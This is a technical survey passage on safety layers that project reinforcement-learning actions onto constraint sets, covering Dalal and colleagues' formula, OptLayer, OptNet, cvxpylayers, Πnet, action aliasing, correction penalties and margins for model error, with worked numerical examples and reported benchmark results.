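Dalal and colleagues tested the layer in a physics simulator. In the two Ball tasks, the agent sets the velocity of a ball that has to follow a jumping target, either on a line or inside a cube. The episode ends if the ball leaves the permitted region. In the two Spaceship tasks, the agent controls the thrust of a ship that has to reach a fixed target, either in a corridor or in a diamond-shaped arena. The episode ends if the ship touches a wall.

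The constraint model for each task was fitted to data from 1,000 episodes of random actions. The layer enforced stricter limits than the tasks did, to leave room for inertia. The ball could move between 0 and 1 in each dimension, but the layer began to correct it outside 0.1 to 0.9. For the ship, the layer's limit was 0.05 from each wall of a corridor of width 1.

The policy was trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm whose policy outputs one definite action per state. In ten training runs per task, each with a different random seed, the agent with the safety layer never broke a task's limits in the evaluation episodes. It also learned faster, and on the Spaceship tasks DDPG found a good policy only with the layer. Part of this advantage arises because a violation ends the episode, so an agent that keeps hitting walls rarely reaches the target and rarely receives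 a reward.

They compared the layer with reward shaping, which subtracts a penalty whenever the agent comes within a certain distance of a wall. They tried six distances from 0.08 to 0.23, and at every one a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation. The best distance differed from task to task without a clear pattern. On the Spaceship tasks, the penalty made the returns worse.

*OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) reported the same difficulty with a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. With a collision penalty of 20, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle. With a penalty of 1,000, it collided less but stayed near its starting position regardless of the target. The arm earned similar rewards with penalties of 100 and 200, but collided half as often with the larger one. The agent also has to collide before it can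 learn from a penalty.

No violations occurred in 40 training runs, which is encouraging, but the tasks were easy in several respects. The same action in the same state always had the same result. Actions had at most three components, the walls never moved, and the data for the constraint model came from the same simulator as the tests. The tests therefore did not cover random disturbances, worn parts or moving obstacles.

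The fixed gap is also a weak substitute for a control-invariant set, because the layer doesn't check whether the gap is wide enough for the ship to stop from its current speed. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their approach suits systems where correcting one or a few actions is enough to avoid a violation, given reasonable slack in the limits.

### Where the formula fails with two limits

When there are several limits, Dalal and colleagues calculate a multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each one and apply only the correction with the largest multiplier. This assumes that at most one limit is active, meaning it has a positive multiplier in the full quadratic program. They argue that an agent moving among obstacles usually has only one nearest obstacle, and they report no problems near corners in their tasks.

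Suppose instead that two motors have the limits $a_1 \le 0.5$ and $a_2 \le 0.5$, and the policy proposes $(1.0, 0.9)$. In the notation above, $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (0, 1)$. The multipliers are 0.5 and 0.4, so the formula corrects only the first component and returns $(0.5, 0.9)$. The second motor still exceeds its limit by 0.4. The full quadratic program returns $(0.5, 0.5)$.

Adding up the corrections would work in this example because the two limits affect different components. If the second limit is $a_1 + a_2 \le 1$ instead, the multipliers are 0.5 and 0.45, and adding both corrections gives $(0.05, 0.45)$. That action is safe but much too cautious, since the nearest safe action is still $(0.5, 0.5)$.

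The formula can fail even when only one limit is active at the solution. It evaluates each limit at the proposed action, which may break limits that the corrected action would satisfy. The size of $\lambda_i$ also depends on the units the engineer uses for the limit. For the limits $a_1 + a_2 \le 1$ and $a_1 \le 0.8$ with the same proposal, $(1.0, 0.9)$, the multipliers are 0.45 and 0.2, and the formula correctly returns $(0.55, 0.45)$. If the engineer instead writes the second limit as the equivalent $0.1\,a_1 \le 0.08$, its multiplier rises to 2. The formula then selects that limit and returns $(0.8, 0.9)$, which breaks the other limit by 0.7.

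Comparing the lengths of the corrections, $\lambda_i \lVert g_i \rVert$, removes the dependence on units. The actions that satisfy all limits are a subset of those that satisfy any one limit, so reaching the subset takes a correction at least as long as the one for any single limit. If only one limit is active, the correction for that limit satisfies all of them, and no other single correction can be longer. In that case, choosing the longest correction is right. An implementation can test whether only one limit is active by rechecking every limit at the corrected action.

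Clipping an action to its allowed range after the projection can push the prediction back over the safety limit. Suppose each fan command must lie between −1 and 1, the temperature is 0.88, and the policy proposes $(1, -1)$. With the same $g$ as before, the prediction is 0.93 and the formula returns $(0.76, -1.12)$. Clipping the second component to −1 raises the prediction to 0.906, above the limit of 0.90. The full program includes the command range as a constraint and returns $(0.7, -1)$, for which the prediction is exactly 0.90.

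Dalal and colleagues mention two ways to avoid a general solver. If at most $m$ limits can be active, the layer can try every combination of $m$ limits and keep the best feasible result. With 20 limits and $m = 2$, that means trying 190 pairs. The engineer can also merge limits, for example by training a single network on the distance to the nearer of two walls. Merging gave similar results in a rough test on their simplest task, but they leave merging more than a few limits to future work.

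### Layers that solve the full quadratic program

An optimization layer handles all linear limits together:

$$\min_a\; \tfrac12 \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad G a \le b$$

Each row of $G$ and the matching entry of $b$ represent one limit. For a learned limit, the row is $g_i(s)^\top$ and the entry is $c_{i,\max} - c_i(s)$. A command range adds two rows per action component. The constraint models of Dalal and colleagues fit into this program unchanged.

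*OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) made it practical to place such a program inside a neural network. Its layer uses an interior-point method, which starts from a rough guess and repeatedly reduces the error in the KKT conditions. Each iteration solves a system of linear equations, and the computation grows with the cube of the system's size. Training needs many solutions at once, so the solver processes a whole batch on a graphics processor (GPU). It solved batches more than 100 times faster than Gurobi and CPLEX, two leading commercial solvers. The same calculation supplies the gradients for training.

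Amos and Kolter designed the layer to learn constraints from examples, and their network learned the rules of a small Sudoku from solved puzzles. In a safety layer, the engineer specifies the constraints or learns them separately, and only the policy changes during training.

Pham and colleagues used this design in OptLayer for an industrial robot arm, a few months before Dalal and colleagues published their formula. The action is the change in each joint angle over the next time step. Suppose the step lasts 0.01 seconds, a joint may turn at up to 1 radian per second, and its angle must stay below 1.5 radians. If the joint is at 1.495 radians, the speed limit allows changes from −0.01 to 0.01 radians, and the angle limit lowers the upper end to 0.005. The rows for the speed limit are the same at every step, while those for the angle limit depend on the current angle. Checking one step ahead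 is enough for these limits because the action sets the next angle directly.

Pham and colleagues trained the arm to reach targets in three dimensions while avoiding obstacles, in simulation and on the real robot, and report that the arm satisfied the constraints throughout. They wrote the constraints by hand, which requires a good description of the arm and its surroundings but removes the need to collect unsafe data.

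Writing $G$ and $b$ by hand is tedious and error-prone. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019) introduced cvxpylayers, software that converts a problem written in nearly mathematical notation into a PyTorch or TensorFlow layer. It also accepts limits that are convex but not linear, such as a limit on a drone's total speed, $\sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2 + v_z^2} \le 5$, which a finite number of linear limits can only approximate.

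Butler and Kwon (2021), in *Efficient differentiable quadratic programming layers*, note that OptNet may be impractical for problems with a moderate or large number of variables. They report that the solver behind cvxpylayers is about ten times faster on average when most entries of the constraint matrix are zero, and that solvers that use a GPU are often the better choice for batches. *Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers* (2024) describes dQP, which lets an engineer use any quadratic-program solver as a layer. A fast solver that already runs on the robot can therefore also be used in training. At the time, dQP did not fully support parallel or GPU computation.

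### Πnet: splitting the projection into two easy ones

A general solver does more than a safety layer requires, because a projection is an especially simple quadratic program. Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), in *Πnet*, exploit this with a method called operator splitting. For limits of the form $l \le Ga \le u$, they introduce an auxiliary variable $v = Ga$ and describe the safe actions with two sets:

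- all pairs $(a, v)$ for which $v = Ga$
- all pairs $(a, v)$ for which $l \le v \le u$

Projecting onto either set is easy, since the equation requires a matrix multiplication and the range requires only clipping. The algorithm alternates between the two projections while pulling $a$ towards the proposal, and converges to the nearest action that satisfies both conditions.

In practice, the layer must stop after a fixed number of rounds. Grontas and colleagues order the steps so that the output always satisfies the equality constraints exactly but may slightly violate the inequalities. They accept a solution if no constraint is violated by more than 0.001. The number of rounds needed depends heavily on how the problem is prepared. On their large benchmark, automatic tuning alone set the number at 350. When they first rescaled the rows and columns of the constraint matrix to similar sizes,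 50 rounds were enough and the errors were smaller.

The sets must be convex, which excludes many collision limits. If a robot has to stay at least a metre away from a pillar, its allowed positions surround a circular hole. Every point on the rim is equally near the centre of the hole, so the projection from there has no unique answer. Grontas and colleagues used Πnet to plan paths for up to 15 vehicles with limits on position, velocity, acceleration and jerk, but left collision avoidance between vehicles to future work. A layer can instead use a straight boundary on the robot's side of the pillar, but this also forbids some safe positions. A linear constraint model $c(s) + g(s)^\top a$ also draws a straight boundary, but only safe data or a margin can ensure that it lies on the safe side of the true one.

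### Projecting production plans

Projection layers are also useful outside robotics. Helm, Doerr and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Constraints, Smooth Gradients*, train a policy that decides how many units of each item a factory network should produce in each period. A plan cannot use more components than are in stock or more capacity than the machines have. These limits are known exactly, so the layer needs no learned constraint model. Producing nothing is always possible, so the safe action set is never empty.

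A common way to repair a plan that exceeds its limits is to scale all quantities down by the same factor. This suits a single shared limit but wastes capacity when the limits differ. With limits $a_1 \le 0.5$ and $a_2 \le 1$, scaling turns a proposal of $(1.0, 0.9)$ into $(0.5, 0.45)$, although the second quantity was already within its limit. The projection changes only the first quantity and returns $(0.5, 0.9)$.

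Helm and colleagues measure distance with a weight $w_i > 0$ for each item:

$$\tfrac12 \sum_i w_i\,(a_i - \hat a_i)^2$$

A larger weight on a component of the action makes the layer change that component less. Equal weights worked just as well in their tests. Weights matter more when the components have different units. If an engineer records a speed in centimetres per second instead of metres per second, the squared deviation grows by a factor of 10,000, and the layer will change almost any other component before it changes the speed.

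Production quantities must also be whole numbers. Rounding to the nearest integer could break a limit, and rounding down leaves capacity unused. Helm and colleagues round down, then go through the items in order of priority and add one unit wherever the plan stays feasible and moves no further from the proposal. Suppose two items share a capacity of 2 and the policy proposes $(1.3, 1.1)$. The projection gives $(1.1, 0.9)$, which rounds down to $(1, 0)$. A second unit of the first item would move the plan further from 1.3, so it isn't added. A unit of the second item brings the plan closer to 1.1, so the result is $(1, 1)$.

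On an industry benchmark from ASML, which makes chip production machines, rounding down alone raised costs by 12% to 36%, with the largest increases where capacity was tight. The full method cut costs by 0.9% to 1.8% compared with the best known policy. Training diverged when the gradients left out the effect of the projection.

The rounding step works because producing less never breaks a limit, but many safety limits lack this property. For example, a vehicle that must brake with at least a certain force becomes unsafe if the layer rounds that force down.

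### Solving times and leftover errors

Grontas and colleagues timed several layers on problems with 100 variables and 100 constraints, and on problems with 1,000 of each. The times below include a small policy network. JAXopt is a software library that runs a general quadratic-program solver on a GPU.

| Problem | Layer | One problem | 1,024 problems together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 variables | cvxpylayers, on a CPU | 12.0 ms | 2,592 ms |
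| 100 variables | JAXopt, on a GPU | 13.4 ms | 137 ms |
| 100 variables | Πnet, on a CPU | 5.2 ms | 96 ms |
| 100 variables | Πnet, on a GPU | 6.5 ms | 13.5 ms |
| 1,000 variables | JAXopt, on a GPU | 57.8 ms | 19,430 ms |
| 1,000 variables | Πnet, on a GPU | 6.3 ms | 280 ms |

The differences are largest for batches, so the choice of layer matters most in training. In operation, a robot solves one problem at a time and needs no gradients, so an ordinary solver can be the fastest. On a convex benchmark with 100 variables, the solver OSQP took 1.9 milliseconds, or 0.6 when it could reuse work from the previous problem, while Πnet took 5.5. The inventory layer of Helm and colleagues took 1.2 milliseconds for 10 items and 4.5 for 100 on a single processor core. Most of these problems are much larger than the projection for a typical robot arm, which has six or seven joints.

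A control loop needs every action on time, so the slowest case matters more than the typical one. On small problems with a curved constraint, cvxpylayers took 8.6 milliseconds in the median case but 65.7 in the slowest. The slowest case would overrun the 20 milliseconds between control steps on the simulated quadrotor of Yun and colleagues. Πnet had a slightly higher median of 9.1 milliseconds, but its slowest case took only 11.4. Running a fixed number of rounds helps keep the time predictable.

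On the problems with 100 variables, the largest remaining constraint violation per problem averaged 0.00005 with cvxpylayers and rounded to zero at five decimal places with Πnet. An error this small is harmless for most physical limits, but it is still strictly a violation. The engineer can compensate by tightening each limit by the solver's tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.001 and the limit is 0.5, the layer would project onto $a \le 0.499$.

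A solver can also run out of time or stop without a valid answer. Before the machine executes an action, the layer should calculate $Ga$, a single matrix multiplication, and compare the result with the original limits. If the check fails or no answer arrives by the deadline, the backup controller should take over.

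## Training a policy whose actions are corrected

At every step, the policy proposes an action $\hat a$, and the safety layer corrects it to $a^*$, which the machine executes. The designer has to choose which of the two actions the learning algorithm uses. This choice affects how much reward the trained policy earns and how it behaves if the safety layer fails.

### Why the layer belongs in training

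An engineer could train a policy in a simulator without any limit and add the layer afterwards. The machine would then be safe, but the nearest safe action is not always the best one. Suppose two motors share a load, and the value of an action is

$$Q(a) = -(a_1 - 1)^2 - (a_1 + a_2 - 1)^2.$$

The first term favours running motor 1 at full power, and the second favours a total output of 1. The best action is $(1, 0)$. If motor 1 is limited to 0.5, the projection returns $(0.5, 0)$, which has a value of −0.5. The action $(0.5, 0.5)$ is also safe and has a higher value, −0.25, because motor 2 makes up for the missing power.

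Q-learning learns the value of every action and then picks the best. If that action is unsafe, projecting it onto the safe set may not give the best safe action. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, therefore recommend searching for the best action inside the safe set instead. Algorithms that train a policy network can avoid this loss of performance by training with the projection layer in place, so that the policy adapts to the corrections.

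Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, compared policies trained with and without a safety filter on a simulated quadrotor flying a figure eight. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples actions from a distribution that the policy network outputs. The policy trained without the filter earned a return of 222 out of 250 on its own, but 200 when they added the filter. A policy trained with the filter earned 214. Its training also started every episode in a state that the filter could certify, and included a small penalty for corrections.

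Training with the filter reduced the share of training steps that broke a limit from 82.8% to 0.22%, but each step took about five times as long. The remaining violations occurred because the filter used slack variables. On a real quadrotor, the policy trained with the filter achieved a return of 316 out of a maximum of 375, compared with 264 for the policy trained without it.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering actions during training need not lower the performance that a safe policy can eventually reach. However, a filter that blocks many safe actions, for example because its backup controller is weak, still rules out the policies that use those actions.

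### Two places for the layer

The critics in this section estimate an action value $Q(s, a)$, the reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. The critic's input depends on whether the layer is part of the environment or part of the policy.

With the layer in the environment, the learning algorithm treats the correction as part of the machine's unknown behaviour. It stores the proposal $\hat a$ with the reward and the next state, and the critic estimates the value of proposals. For a policy that outputs one definite action per state, the gradient is the usual one:

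$$\nabla_\theta J_r = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\;\nabla_{\hat a} Q(s, \hat a)\big]$$

With the layer in the policy, the corrected action counts as the policy's output. The algorithm stores $a^*$, and the critic estimates the value of safe actions only. The gradient then has to pass through the projection:

$$\nabla_\theta J_r = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\; M(s)\;\nabla_{a} Q(s, a^*)\big]$$

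The matrix $M(s)$ is the Jacobian of the projection. Its entries give the change in each component of $a^*$ per unit change in each component of $\hat a$. Computing it requires an optimization layer that supplies gradients. The algorithm must also project actions again for every batch of stored steps, whereas a projection layer in the environment runs only when the agent acts.

Gros and colleagues show that mixing the two versions, by training the critic on corrected actions but leaving $M$ out of the update, generally biases the gradient. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) tests this mixture, which several earlier papers had used as a baseline. The update uses the critic's slope at the proposal, but the critic was trained only on safe actions, so its slope at an unsafe proposal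 is unreliable. On a two-joint arm with a limit on total torque, the average return was −4.7 with the mixture and 17.8 when the critic was trained on proposals instead.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two correct versions have the same optimal value in every state. In both, a state leads to a proposal, the proposal to a corrected action, and the corrected action to a reward and a next state. The versions differ only in whether the correction counts as the last step of the policy or the first step of the environment. The same $\theta$ therefore gives the same expected reward in both. The proof does not show that training will find the optimum, and in practice the two versions can stall at different suboptimal policies.

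### Action aliasing

In the server-room example, the temperature limit had $g = (0.10, 0.05)$, and the layer changed the proposal $(0.8, 0.4)$ to $(0.4, 0.2)$. It also changes $(0.6, 0.3)$ and $(1.2, 0.6)$ to $(0.4, 0.2)$. All three proposals therefore give the same temperature and the same reward, although without correction they would exceed the limit by different amounts. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. For a single linear limit, it affects every set of unsafe proposals that differ only by a multiple of $g$.

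The Jacobian shows what this does to training. With one active limit, the formula derived earlier for the corrected action reads

$$a^* = \hat a - \frac{c(s) + g^\top \hat a - c_{\max}}{g^\top g}\, g.$$

Only $\hat a$ and $g^\top \hat a$ depend on the proposal, so the derivative with respect to $\hat a$ is

$$M = I - \frac{g g^\top}{g^\top g}.$$

For the two fans, $g^\top g = 0.0125$, and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

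The second row is −2 times the first, so the matrix has rank one. Multiplying it by $g$ gives zero, so the update contains no information about the direction in which the proposal is unsafe.

Suppose the best action is $(0.2, 0.1)$, well inside the limit, and the critic's slope at $(0.4, 0.2)$ is $(-2, -1)$, which correctly points towards the best action. Multiplying this slope by $M$ gives $(0, 0)$, so the proposal stays at $(0.8, 0.4)$ and the room stays at its temperature limit. If the slope were $(1, 1)$, the result would be $(-0.2, 0.4)$, which moves the proposal parallel to the limit, slowing the second fan more and the first fan less.

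Each additional independent active limit removes another direction, so $M$ is zero with two such limits and two action components, or with one limit and one component. For example, when the layer reduces the warehouse robot's proposal from 3.6 to 2 m/s, a slightly different proposal would still become 2 m/s, so the derivative is zero.

Gros and colleagues also derive the Jacobian for curved limits, where the remaining part of the gradient can shrink too. If a drone's total speed may not exceed 5 m/s and the policy outputs 10 m/s, the layer halves the gradient along the limit.

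In *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) observed the effect in a simulated system that distributes 150 bikes among five stations. With OptLayer as the last layer of the policy, the gradient with respect to the corrected action was never zero, but the gradient with respect to the proposal was close to zero for most of training, and the policy made almost no progress. They point out that the problem can be worst early on, when an untrained network's proposals may lie far from the safe set.

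Placing the layer in the environment removes $M$ from the update, but aliasing then affects the critic. All three fan proposals earn the same reward, so a perfect critic gives them the same value and has no slope along $g$. Markgraf and colleagues prove this, and add that an imperfect critic can leave some useful slope. If the layer is in the policy instead, $M$ removes that direction from the update however good the critic is.

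### When the two versions are identical

Many algorithms draw the proposal at random from a distribution $\pi_\theta(\hat a \mid s)$. Their update makes a proposal more likely if it led to more reward than expected:

$$\nabla_\theta J_r = \mathbb{E}\big[A\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\hat a \mid s)\big]$$

The advantage $A$ is the amount by which the reward exceeded the expectation. The formula uses the probability of the proposal because the probability density of the corrected action would be hard to use. The layer moves many proposals onto the boundary of the safe set, where that density becomes infinite. Gros and colleagues prove that the algorithm gets an unbiased gradient by combining the probability of the proposal with the advantage of the executed action.

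Some of these algorithms estimate the advantage from state values alone. They add up terms of the form

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

with less weight on later steps. No action appears in this expression, so it makes no difference whether the algorithm regards $\hat a$ or $a^*$ as the action taken. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, from the same initial parameters, both versions then produce the same $\theta$ after every update. Passing gradients through the layer would achieve nothing here, and the engineer can leave it in the environment. The proof covers algorithms that follow directly from the formula above, such as advantage actor-critic (A2C). It does not cover PPO, which modifies the formula.

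Aliasing can still slow such an algorithm down, because proposals that differ only along $g$ receive the same reward. The algorithm learns about that direction only when some of its random proposals fall inside the safe set.

### Three ways to penalize corrections

A penalty on the size of the correction makes aliased proposals distinguishable again. With the layer in the environment, the engineer can subtract it from the reward:

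$$r' = r - w\,\lVert \hat a - a^* \rVert^2$$

With a weight of $w = 1$, the penalties for the fan proposals $(0.6, 0.3)$, $(0.8, 0.4)$ and $(1.2, 0.6)$ are 0.05, 0.2 and 0.8. The critic's value estimates now increase towards the safe set. They also include future penalties, so a safe action that leads to corrections later has a lower value.

The same change to the reward does not solve the problem when the layer is in the policy, because $M$ still removes the slope along $g$. A per-sample loss avoids $M$ by adding the penalty directly to the policy's training objective. The gradient of this loss with respect to the proposal is $2w(\hat a - a^*)$. For $w = 1$ and the proposal $(0.8, 0.4)$, the gradient is also $(0.8, 0.4)$, which is a multiple of $g$. Training moves the proposal against this gradient, towards the limit.

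The per-sample loss pulls the proposed action toward the safety limit, but the pull weakens as the action approaches the limit and disappears when it gets there. If each update removes a tenth of the remaining distance, the proposed action never crosses into the safe set. The per-sample loss alone can therefore leave the policy near $(0.4, 0.2)$ when the best action is $(0.2, 0.1)$. The loss also doesn't account for later corrections.

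To overcome both weaknesses, Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, an additional network that estimates the total present and future penalties for a proposal. The policy update combines the gradient through the layer with a term that lowers this estimate. The penalty critic's gradient does not pass through $M$ and need not vanish at the boundary, so it can move the proposal into the interior of the safe set.

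### Results on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues compared these methods on four simulated tasks:

- A pendulum and a quadrotor must reach a resting point and stay there. The resting point is safe, so safety and performance mostly agree.
- In the seeker task, a robot must take the shortest path to a goal. At least one obstacle always lies in between, so the best safe action is often on the boundary of the safe set.
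- An energy manager controls a battery and a heat pump. It must keep a building between 18 and 24 degrees at low cost.

They used A2C and twin delayed DDPG (TD3), a refined version of DDPG. They trained each method seven times and evaluated every run with ten random seeds. They tried four penalty weights from 0.1 to 2. The table gives the average returns with TD3, and values closer to zero are better. The columns for the three remedies show the best result among the four weights, so they somewhat overstate how well the remedies perform.

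| Task | Layer in environment | With reward penalty | Layer in policy | With per-sample loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Seeker | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the layer in the policy did clearly worse than the layer in the environment on every task except the pendulum. Several of its training runs failed to converge, while none failed with the layer in the environment. Both remedies raised its return on all four tasks. In a statistical comparison, at least one of them always matched or beat the layer in the environment with a reward penalty. The penalty critic did better where good actions lie inside the safe set, and the per-sample loss did better on the seeker task, where good actions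 lie on the boundary.

These gains required much more computing time. Without remedies, training with the layer in the policy took 3.6 times as long as with the layer in the environment on the seeker task, 6 times on the pendulum and about 12 times on the other two tasks. The ratio grew with the complexity of the projection. All runs used cvxpylayers on one processor, so a faster solver could narrow the gap.

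With A2C, the two unmodified versions earned identical returns on all four tasks, as expected from the proof. On the pendulum, both earned a poor return of −177. The best reward penalty raised the return to −24.6, and the best per-sample loss raised it to −7.1.

The penalty weight must be chosen carefully. With TD3 on the pendulum, a reward penalty with $w = 2$ eliminated corrections but lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. With A2C on the seeker task, a weight of 1 increased the number of corrections per episode from 57 to 100 and lowered the return from −19.5 to −50.2. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the seeker result to the difficulty of balancing performance against safety and to the already strong result without a penalty.

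Kasaura and colleagues had earlier reached a similar view of the simpler version after comparing 13 algorithms on robot tasks with various limits, with ten training runs for each combination. Training the critic on proposals, with a penalty for unsafe ones, performed about as well as the specialized methods. Optimization layers took much longer and had no significant advantage. Markgraf and colleagues also recommend the layer in the environment as a strong baseline, especially where a good penalty weight is hard to find. An engineer who uses TD3 or a similar algorithm can then try the layer in the policy if the extra return is worth the computing time.

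### Avoiding the projection's gradient

Lin and colleagues keep the projection but never differentiate through it. For each state in a batch, their algorithm finds the safe action furthest along the critic's gradient. It moves the corrected action a small step towards this one and trains the policy to output the result. This target is always safe, so the policy gradually learns to propose safe actions itself.

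On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a limit on total power, the method scored 6,513, compared with 2,747 for DDPG with a projection and 1,399 for DDPG with OptLayer. But the DDPG baseline was faulty because it trained the critic on corrected actions and then updated the policy at the proposed action. When Kasaura and colleagues ran HalfCheetah with a power limit, the method scored 6,213, while TD3 with the correction layer treated as part of the environment scored 8,255.

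Another option is to replace an unsafe proposal with a safe action other than the nearest one. In α-projection, the layer moves an unsafe proposal in a straight line towards a central point of the safe set and stops at the boundary. Suppose two motors must each stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The nearest-point projection turns both $(1.0, 0.9)$ and $(1.0, 0.6)$ into $(0.5, 0.5)$. With the origin as the centre, α-projection turns them into different actions, $(0.5, 0.45)$ and $(0.5, 0.3)$. Unsafe proposals that lie in the same direction from the centre still end up at the same point.

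Kasaura and colleagues also introduce radial squashing, which shrinks every proposal towards the centre so that no two proposals give the same action. This changes safe proposals too, and one exactly on the boundary moves to 76% of its distance from the centre. With TD3, both maps performed about as well as optimization layers in their tests and needed much less time. Radial squashing did poorly with another algorithm, soft actor-critic, under two of the limits on the two-joint arm.

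In *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024) first train one network to generate all the feasible actions in a state, then train a second to choose among them. They report better results than with action projection, especially when the model of feasible actions was approximate. However, the first network can make mistakes, and they do not aim to guarantee safety.

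### How the policy behaves without the layer

Aliasing also explains why a policy can earn a high return and still propose unsafe actions. Once the layer corrects a proposal, the reward is the same however far outside the safe set the proposal was, so without a penalty, nothing in training pushes proposals back inside. In an extreme case, the quadrotor policy of Yun and colleagues broke through the ceiling in every episode after they removed the layer.

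Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the same dependence at four penalty weights. They trained every policy with the filter and then evaluated it with and without the filter.

| Penalty weight | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy with the highest return under the filter could barely fly the course without it. A penalty weight of 10 lowered the return by about three points but made it the same with or without the filter. Policies trained at every weight still broke the limits when the filter was removed, though less often at higher weights. A larger penalty also made the control signal smoother, because the policy stopped pushing against the limit and being pushed back by the filter.

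The uncorrected policy is therefore a poor fallback if the solver fails or misses its deadline. A trained policy can run without a correction layer only if there is separate evidence that its parameters are safe, for example that they lie in a certified region.

### Logging the corrections

An engineer can measure this dependence by logging $\hat a$ and $a^*$ at every step and calculating how often they differ and by how much. A count of violations does not measure it, because the count is zero whether the layer corrects every action or none. On HalfCheetah, Lin and colleagues found that the actions proposed by their own method broke the limit on 3% of steps and those proposed by three standard algorithms did so on more than 75%, although every executed action was within the limit.

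The log should include both the frequency and the size of corrections. A policy corrected by 0.01 on every step has the same average correction as one corrected by 1 on every hundredth step. The first probably works close to the limit, which can be the best behaviour on a task like the seeker's, while the second occasionally outputs an action far outside the safe set. If the components of the action have different units, the engineer should divide each component's correction by its permitted range.

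During training, the number of corrections is most informative when read alongside the return. On the quadrotor task of Markgraf and colleagues, a reward penalty with $w = 2$ reduced the corrections from 194 to 46 per episode and improved the return from −49.4 to −42.8. The policy had learned to choose more actions that needed no correction. On the energy task, a penalty with $w = 1$ reduced the corrections from 17 to zero, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1, which suggests that the policy had become too cautious. When the layer was part of the policy and no remedy was used, the quadrotor needed about 200 corrections per episode and had the worst return of all the TD3 versions. Constant corrections and a poor return are expected when aliasing has stalled the training.

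## Allowing for errors in the learned constraint model

When a safety layer corrects an action, it moves the predicted outcome exactly onto the limit, so any underestimate in the prediction becomes a violation. In the server room, the temperature was 0.85, the limit was 0.90 and the learned sensitivities were $g = (0.10, 0.05)$. The layer changed the proposal $(0.8, 0.4)$ to $(0.4, 0.2)$, with a predicted temperature of 0.90. Suppose that slowing a fan really heats the room 20% more than the constraint model predicts, so the true sensitivities are $(0.12, 0.06)$. The corrected action then gives

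$$0.85 + 0.12 \cdot 0.4 + 0.06 \cdot 0.2 = 0.91.$$

If the constraint model is wrong, the room can get too hot even when the layer calculates the projection correctly. A guarantee for each step is only as good as that model. The engineer can compensate for model error by tightening the limit, but needs a bound on the error to know by how much.

### Where the errors come from

Predictions can be wrong for five reasons, which call for different remedies:

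- Regression error: the network has learned the wrong sensitivities from limited data, as in the example above.
- Linearization error: the model is linear in the action, but the real quantity may curve. If slowing the first fan by $a$ heats the room by $0.10a + 0.05a^2$, a slope of 0.10 is accurate near zero and 0.05 too low at $a = 1$.
- Unfamiliar states or actions: a network fitted to winter records may be badly wrong in a heatwave.
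- Measurement noise: the layer adds the predicted change to a sensor reading. If the sensor reads 0.01 too low, the room ends up 0.01 warmer than predicted.
- Random dynamics: the same action in the same state can have different results. Dalal and colleagues note that the model can then predict the expected value. If the randomness is symmetric, an action whose expected outcome lies exactly on the limit breaks it half the time.

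More data of the same kind reduces only the regression error. Zhao and colleagues point out in their paper on policy optimization that all layers with a learned safety estimate allow safety violations when that estimate is imperfect, and that layers based on quadratic programs add the linearization error.

Linearizing around the proposed action $\hat a$ instead of around zero makes the model most accurate for small corrections. If the curvature is at most $L$, the linearization error is at most $\tfrac12 L \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2$, so doubling the length of the correction quadruples this bound. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) linearizes around the proposed action and also trains the policy to propose actions close to the corrected ones, partly to keep this error small.

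### Tightening the limit

Write $\hat c(s, a) = c(s) + g(s)^\top a$ for the prediction. Suppose that the true value never exceeds the prediction by more than $\varepsilon$, for any permitted action:

$$c(s') - \hat c(s, a) \le \varepsilon$$

The layer then enforces $\hat c(s,a) \le c_{\max} - \varepsilon$ instead of the original limit. For whichever action it returns,

$$c(s') \le \hat c(s, a) + \varepsilon \le c_{\max}.$$

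The safety margin $\varepsilon$ has to cover only underestimates. Overestimates make the layer more cautious than necessary, but not unsafe.

With a margin of 0.01, the limit in the server room becomes 0.89, and the layer computes:

- excess: $0.95 - 0.89 = 0.06$
- multiplier: $\lambda = 0.06 / 0.0125 = 4.8$
- corrected action: $(0.8, 0.4) - 4.8 \cdot (0.10, 0.05) = (0.32, 0.16)$
- true temperature: $0.85 + 0.12 \cdot 0.32 + 0.06 \cdot 0.16 = 0.898$

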